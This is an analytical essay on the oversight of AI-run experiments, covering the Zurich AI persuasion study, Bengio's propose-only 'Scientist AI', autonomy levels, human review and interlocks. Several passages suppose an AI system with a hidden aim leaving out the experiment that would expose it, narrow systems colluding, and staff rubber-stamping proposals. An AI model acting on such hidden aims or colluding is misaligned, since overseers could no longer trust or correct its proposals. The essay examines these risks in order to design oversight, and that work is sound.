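Research ethics allows for such cases. US federal rules, for example, let a board waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The rules also call for an explanation afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich experiment would have had trouble meeting the first condition, because strangers with invented histories of trauma were trying to change people's minds about personal matters. It may not have met the second either, because the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to read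 arguments from people and machines without knowing which was which. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users.

An ethics committee had reviewed the plan. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The moderators said that the plan the committee reviewed used arguments based on users' values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

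An AI agent that learns from its results may change the treatment many times a day, and an ethics board that meets once a month cannot review each change. The board could instead approve limits in advance, such as which topics the agent may raise, what it may claim about itself, how long a session may last and which signs of distress must end it. Software outside the agent would enforce these limits, which would work much like operating limits in a chemistry laboratory. Any change beyond them would have to go back to the board.

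The researchers also falsely told the language model, in its instructions, that the users had given informed consent. Even a model that refuses to experiment on unwilling people cannot protect them if it cannot check what its operator says. Someone outside the research team has to verify the consent, for the same reason that a remote laboratory has to verify its customers.

### Who answers for a study that no person designed

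In the Zurich case, it was clear whom to hold responsible, because people chose the forum, approved the deception and posted the arguments the model wrote. If an AI system had chosen the question, the participants and the treatment by itself, an injured participant would still need someone to complain to, because the system cannot pay compensation, lose its position or give an ethics board an explanation that commits anyone to act differently.

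*Safe-SDL* divides responsibility in a laboratory by task. Scientists are responsible for the purpose and ethics of the research. Safety engineers and compliance officers are responsible for the operating limits, and the companies that build and install the equipment are responsible for its reliability. The software records which part of each decision came from the AI system and which from a person, so that investigators can trace an accident to its source.

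A similar division could work for studies on people, with a named researcher who answers for the design even if an AI system wrote it. But a complete record does not help much if nobody understood the study when it began. A researcher's signature gives participants little protection if the researcher cannot explain the plan's purpose, its risks and the reasons for its procedures. An ethics board can check this by questioning the researcher before recruitment starts, without help from the AI system, and can refuse approval if the answers are poor.

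## Who should propose, approve and carry out experiments

An AI system can propose an experiment, an ethics board can decide whether to approve it, and a researcher can carry it out. People disagree about how many of these jobs software should do. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want advanced AI systems to propose experiments and people to approve and carry them out. Many researchers who build automated laboratories would let a system run experiments within limits that people set. Advocates of wider autonomy would let it conduct whole research programmes with little supervision.

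### A system that only proposes

The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory gets a probability in proportion to

P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor favours short theories. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's probability. It has to explain the data 1,024 times better to become equally probable.

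Considering several theories at once makes the Scientist AI safer. Suppose two equally probable theories fit the evidence, and one implies that a new additive will poison the pond beside the field. A program that settles on a single theory could pick the other one and declare the additive safe. The Scientist AI would put the chance of poisoning at 50%.

Its research cycle has four steps:

1. The world model samples theories that fit the data so far, with more probable theories appearing more often.
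2. An experiment generator samples possible experiments, favouring those that should give more information about which theory is right.
3. A guardrail estimates the chance that each experiment would do harm, and rejects it if that chance is too high.
4. People carry out one of the remaining experiments and add the result to the data.

To avoid scoring every experiment in full in the second step, Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate the information gain from imaginary experiments. For each one, the software picks an experiment, draws a theory, and draws a result as if that theory were true. It then calculates

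log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)]

For the farmer's trial of the additive, this comes to 0.54 bits if the additive works and the trial is positive, and 1.07 bits if it fails and the trial is negative. The two misleading combinations give −1.93 and −1.63 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the four values average 0.39 bits, the same as the information gain calculated earlier. After enough examples, the network can predict the average for a new experiment without going through all the cases.

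The guardrail assesses harm separately, using several readings of a safety rule. Suppose the rule is "do not damage the neighbour's pond", and an experiment has a 3% chance of clouding the water for a day and a 0.5% chance of killing the fish. The experiment passes a 1% threshold if the rule covers only dead fish, but fails if the rule also covers cloudy water. The guardrail applies the threshold to the chance of breaking the rule on at least one plausible reading, so it rejects the experiment.

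Some recent discoveries support this division of labour. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, describes three cases in which laboratory tests confirmed ideas from systems of language-model agents. One system designed small antibody fragments that bound to variants of the COVID-19 virus, another suggested new uses for existing drugs, and a third proposed a treatment for an eye disease. In every case people chose the problem and carried out the physical experiments. But these systems were agents in other respects, so their success is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

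When Bengio and colleagues described the Scientist AI, it was still a research plan. Researchers had used its main method for sampling theories only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody had shown that it would scale. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models as guardrails, though they did not expect these to be perfectly reliable.

### How a proposal can still do harm

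A system without robots can still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. Suppose a program forecasts a shortage of fertiliser, and farmers respond by stocking up and causing one. If it had forecast a sufficient supply, nobody would have stocked up, and that forecast would have been right too. A program trained only for accuracy could give either answer, and its answer would in effect determine whether there was a shortage.

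Bengio and colleagues reply mainly with the imagined world described earlier, where the system has no influence and only one forecast is correct. A second copy of the system can judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. But if a question assumes something the system considers impossible, any probability counts as a correct answer, so the guardrail has to reject such questions.

This reply works well for predicting results, since the chance that a trial comes out positive does not depend on who suggested it, but less well for the list of proposals. A laboratory that always runs the first experiment on the list will learn only about the questions that the system ranks highly. If the system had a hidden aim, it could also leave out the experiment that would expose that aim. Bengio and colleagues consider hidden aims unlikely, because a theory that includes one is longer and probably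 predicts the data less well, but they say this needs more research. A laboratory could reduce its dependence on the list by running some experiments that people or a different program proposed.

Someone could also ask the system to design a weapon. The guardrail is meant to block the answer, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse and that laws and treaties are also needed.

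### When approval becomes a formality

The safety of a system that only proposes experiments depends heavily on the person who approves or rejects them. King warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. A reviewer needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. A reviewer who must approve 1,000 operations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each.

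Even a reviewer with enough time can make decisions worse. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two working together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than the person, adding the person often lowered performance. People may accept wrong advice because it sounds authoritative, or reject good advice because they do not understand it.

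These findings come from experiments on how well people and AI systems do tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers who watch for rare accidents. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten harmless experiments lowers the average quality of decisions, but may be worth having if she also prevents an explosion. This depends on how many accidents she prevents and how valuable the blocked experiments would have been.

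Users of the Scientist AI could get better explanations by asking for the reasons behind an answer, then for the reasons behind those reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that some answers would remain hard to interpret, just as a physicist may sense how water will flow without being able to explain every step.

A reader can also learn nothing from a fluent explanation. King describes a stricter standard, from the computer scientist Donald Michie, under which an explanation succeeds only if it improves a person's own performance. In one experiment that met this standard, people could not reliably work out a rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when a program stated it. A laboratory could similarly test its reviewers by asking them to predict what would happen if the dose doubled or the cooling failed. A reviewer who can't do this after reading the explanation is not ready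 to approve the experiment.

King points out that junior scientists learn judgement through routine work such as preparing samples and inspecting data. If machines do all of this work, the next generation of reviewers may not recognise a bad result. Laboratories may therefore have to let trainees do some experiments by hand, even if a robot would be faster.

### When repeated proposals add up to an agent

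A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without changing its code by asking what an agent should do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. Their system keeps no memory between questions, and they would have the guardrail reject dangerous requests. But the user can supply the missing memory by including earlier results in each new question.

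The research cycle has the same structure, since every result goes back into the data and influences the next proposal. If the staff carried out every proposal without thinking, the laboratory as a whole would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent. The system still differs from such an agent in that it gets no reward for what happens in the laboratory. The staff can also refuse proposals, but this protects people only if the staff sometimes do refuse.

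Bengio and colleagues do not reject all agents. They divide agency into *intelligence* (knowledge and the ability to reason with it), *affordances* (the actions available to a system) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and few affordances. A *narrow agent* has goals, but its knowledge and actions cover only one field.

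One of their examples of a narrow agent is a system that operates robotic equipment for drug discovery. They think people might run such agents safely if the risk of losing control of them is small enough and a Scientist AI checks the actions they propose. Their objection is therefore mainly to general-purpose agents, and many of today's self-driving laboratories could continue under their plan. They also warn, however, that several narrow systems could collude.

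### Running experiments within limits

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a program that picks the next temperature to test to one that picks its own research questions. King defines six levels of autonomy by how much people intervene. The last column applies his definitions to systems from earlier sections.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
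| 0 | Calculates or searches on request | Everything else | A spreadsheet |
| 1 | Performs one scientific task | Define the task and interpret the result | Software that analyses images |
| 2 | Combines several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, approve and pass information along | The yeast laboratory at Chalmers |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments on a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits | PoLARIS, which searched for brighter crystals |
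| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field | Set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | None so far |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself | None so far |

A Scientist AI would be at level 2. The levels measure autonomy, not danger. For example, a level 2 system that proposes changes to a virus needs closer supervision than a level 3 system that mixes food dye. King therefore wants developers to report autonomy separately from reliability and risk.

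Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that an agent's autonomy should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and should increase only as evidence of its reliability builds up. The same agent could adjust a lamp freely but need permission to open a gas valve. King adds that the evidence has to come from the same kind of work, so reading papers well does not show that a system can run a chemistry laboratory.

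Once an AI system has a good record, people can reasonably stop checking its every pipetting step. That record is weak evidence that the system can safely take irreversible actions alone, because it reveals little about rare accidents. King would require a person to explicitly authorise hazardous or irreversible actions, however intelligent the system is, and would also require interlocks that the system cannot override.

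Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend two further limits. The first is to check high-consequence actions against measurements that the agent does not control. If a greenhouse agent proposes to double the heating because its camera shows frost, a separate thermometer should confirm the cold first. This protects against mistakes as well as tampering. The second is to grant permission for one action at a time, so that an agent allowed to open a valve once cannot open it again an hour later for a different reason.

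King also wants each institution to write a *responsibility map* before the system starts. It names the people who may authorise each class of experiment, watch it, stop it, check its conclusions and report accidents. Without it, a night technician who sees something odd may not know whether she is allowed to switch the system off.

These limits don't prevent every problem. An intruder who changed an incubation temperature by two degrees might never trigger an interlock, but could spoil months of results. The people who set the limits may also have overlooked a danger. In a level 3 laboratory, unlike in a propose-only system, people don't review every experiment, so they may miss a problem with a particular one. But the staff can spend their time on the few experiments that need careful thought.

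### The case for wide autonomy

Level 3 systems still work on questions that people define. One reason to go further is the size of some scientific problems. A yeast cell contains thousands of genes, proteins and other molecules that affect one another, and King argues that no individual could keep every mechanism in mind. An organism with 6,000 genes has about 18 million pairs of genes to test for interactions, and each pair could be tested at different temperatures or with different food supplies. People could not approve those experiments one by one, and they might not be able to formulate all the smaller questions. A level 4 system would formulate those questions itself.

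King also argues for automating replication. Scientists get little credit for repeating other people's work, and he doubts that they will ever confirm more than a small fraction of published results by hand. In a partly automated study of claims about breast cancer cells, researchers found significant evidence that 43 results were repeatable, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22. Replication is a good candidate for more autonomy, because people have already run each experiment once and know most of its hazards.

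Another argument for letting AI systems run their own experiments is that they can find out what happens when they try something new, rather than learning only from what people have tried and written down. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued along these lines in 2025. A reviewer might also veto experiments that look pointless but would have taught the system something useful.

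That argument supports giving AI systems more experimental results, but the results are just as informative if a person runs the experiment. Autonomy matters when learning requires far more trials than people can handle. Even then, the system can practise partly in simulation, where mistakes do no harm.

Autonomy saves proportionally more time when experiments are short. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. If a person had spent five minutes approving each one, the search would have taken 22 hours. But for a field trial that lasts 100 days, a full day of review adds only 1%. Long experiments, which include trials on patients and releases into the environment, often have the most serious consequences, and careful approval adds relatively little time to them.

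Laboratories may not be able to use the extra speed anyway, because if physical tests stay slow and expensive, generating ideas faster only leaves more of them waiting to be tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubles roughly every nine years, largely because of clinical trials. Treatments tailored to small groups of patients could make this worse, since each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. King likewise warns that a million agents generating hypotheses could create a bottleneck in verification.

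The record so far also gives little support for removing supervision. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, no AI system has yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without people. King says that his robot scientist Adam did this years ago with yeast genes. They may disagree partly about what counts as working without people, because people had defined Adam's field and the kinds of experiment it could choose. Neither account gives an example of a system that chose its own field, invented its own methods and produced reliable results.

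### Government and private backing

Governments and investors are paying for more automation while this debate continues. In November 2025, a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which brings the national laboratories together around a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific AI models, datasets and automated laboratories. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that by July 2026 the programme had enlisted about two dozen industrial partners and named 26 national science and technology challenges, one of which is to achieve AI-driven autonomous laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has a separate programme to connect laboratories that researchers can operate remotely.

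Private investors are also funding this work. Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million to build robotic "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round to search for new materials. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence for their claims.

This money shows that powerful institutions expect automated experiments to be useful, but not how much supervision the experiments need. A laboratory in which people approve every dangerous step could still be largely autonomous. The shared infrastructure is at an early stage. The roadmap's organisers set 14 milestones in 2025. They now count none as fully achieved, six as partly achieved and seven as open, and they have reworded the other one.

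Four milestones on trust and safety were added to the roadmap in 2026. One is to screen requests at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment, with the aim of doing so within a year. Another, planned for a year later, is to set rules that apply across institutions. If the Genesis Mission connects its laboratories before then, a request could pass from one institution to another before both apply the same checks. The Department of Energy sponsors the roadmap and also funds many of the laboratories involved, so an independent account of the programme's progress would be useful.

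### What a reviewer is worth

The farmer's trial can show when approval pays. The trial had a net value of −1.8, because its cost of 10 and expected damage of 5 came to more than the 13.2 that its information was worth. Suppose a reviewer charges 1 to examine the plan and stops 80% of the trials that would do damage. The expected damage falls from 5 to 1, and the net value becomes

13.2 − 10 − 1 − 1 = 1.2

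More generally, if the reviewer stops a share r of the damaging trials, the net value is

13.2 − 10 − 1 − 5(1 − r)

The net value is zero when r is 0.56, so the trial is not worth running if the reviewer catches fewer than 56% of damaging trials. Suppose she catches 80% when she has an hour for each plan, but only 50% when she has five minutes. With five minutes, the net value drops to −0.3, even if she still charges 1. A laboratory that speeds up its experiments without hiring more reviewers could therefore lose the benefit of review.

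False alarms also matter, because each time the reviewer blocks a harmless trial, the farmer loses 3.2, the value of the trial's information minus its cost. With a detection rate of 80%, the arrangement stops being worthwhile if the reviewer blocks more than about 37% of the harmless trials.

The benefit of review also depends on what would happen without it. If the farmer took the damage to her neighbour's pond into account, she would not run an unreviewed trial, so the reviewer makes her 1.2 better off. If she ignored the damage and ran the trial anyway, the reviewer would prevent expected damage of 4 for a fee of 1, a gain of 3 for her and the neighbour together. Review is therefore most valuable where the person who wants the experiment does not bear the harm, but that person is also the least likely to pay for review voluntarily.

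A reviewed trial may still not be the best option. Consulting the agronomist, who charges 1 for her opinion, leaves the farmer 2 better off, compared with 1.2 for the reviewed trial. Before asking whether an experiment is safe enough, a reviewer should ask whether there is a cheaper way to get the information.

The calculation leaves out three important things, starting with delay. When the payoffs recurred over four seasons, using the first for a trial was worth 147.6 and adopting the additive immediately was worth 144. If the review takes a season before the trial, and the farmer uses the additive in the meantime, the total falls to 36 + 0 + 2 × 49.2 = 134.4. This is less than 144, so the trial is no longer worth waiting for, even if the trial and the review cost nothing.

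It also assumes that the reviewer's 80% success rate applies to the plans she receives. She may have earned that rate in a test that included obvious dangers, which the laboratory's software would already have removed. If she relies on the same hazard model as the software, she will also miss whatever it missed, like the simulation and the controller that shared a model of the reactor. King similarly argues that when people and AI systems have learned from the same papers, their agreement is not independent confirmation. A laboratory should therefore test its reviewers on dangerous plans that its software has failed to catch.

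Finally, the 1% chance of damage covers only the pond. If the additive also kills bees and nobody has considered this, that harm is missing from both the estimate of the damage and the reviewer's checklist. The reviewer can still limit the size of an accident she can't foresee, for example by approving a trial on ten pots in a closed greenhouse, then one on a single plot, and the full trial only after someone has looked for unexpected effects.

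### Deciding how much autonomy to allow

The first question is whether a simulation would be enough. Engineers can use a good geometric model to find out whether a robot arm will hit a shelf, without risking the arm. But a simulation that leaves out bees, as VERID's simulation left out settling dye, would not show that an additive kills them. Agents can usually have wide freedom inside a simulation that is properly sealed off from real equipment.

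When the experiment has to be physical, the system's freedom should depend on how well people have tested its model under similar conditions. If the model has accurately predicted the temperature of one reaction 500 times, there are good grounds for letting the system repeat that reaction with small changes. Those predictions are much weaker grounds for letting it try a new catalyst. A laboratory can set permissions so that the system works alone inside the tested range and must ask for approval before going outside it.

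A mistake matters more if its effects cannot be undone. If the worst result is a wasted plate, the laboratory can let the system make mistakes and learn from them. But if an experiment could cause a death or release an organism that spreads, someone should approve it beforehand. Some experiments have effects that are reversible once but not after many repetitions. A single dose of fertiliser may wash out of a lake within a month, while a hundred doses could change the lake permanently. Permission should therefore cover the total amount as well as each dose.

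The table applies these considerations to four experiments.

| Experiment | Worst likely harm | Who bears it | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting food dye | Wasted plates and time | The laboratory | The system proposes and runs it, and people check some of the results |
| A reaction whose heat nobody has measured | Fire or explosion | Staff and people nearby | The system proposes it, and people approve the first small batch and each increase in size |
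| An additive trial beside a neighbour's pond | Dead fish | The neighbour | The neighbour or an independent reviewer approves it |
| AI-written arguments meant to change people's opinions | Lasting distress | The participants | An ethics board sets limits, participants consent, and the system stays within both |

In the last two rows, people outside the project bear the harm. An owner who risks only her own equipment can reasonably decide how much freedom to give an AI system, even if others think her reckless. She cannot decide this for her neighbour, even if the system is very reliable and the pond would recover easily. The neighbour or his representative needs the power to refuse the trial, and enough notice to use it.
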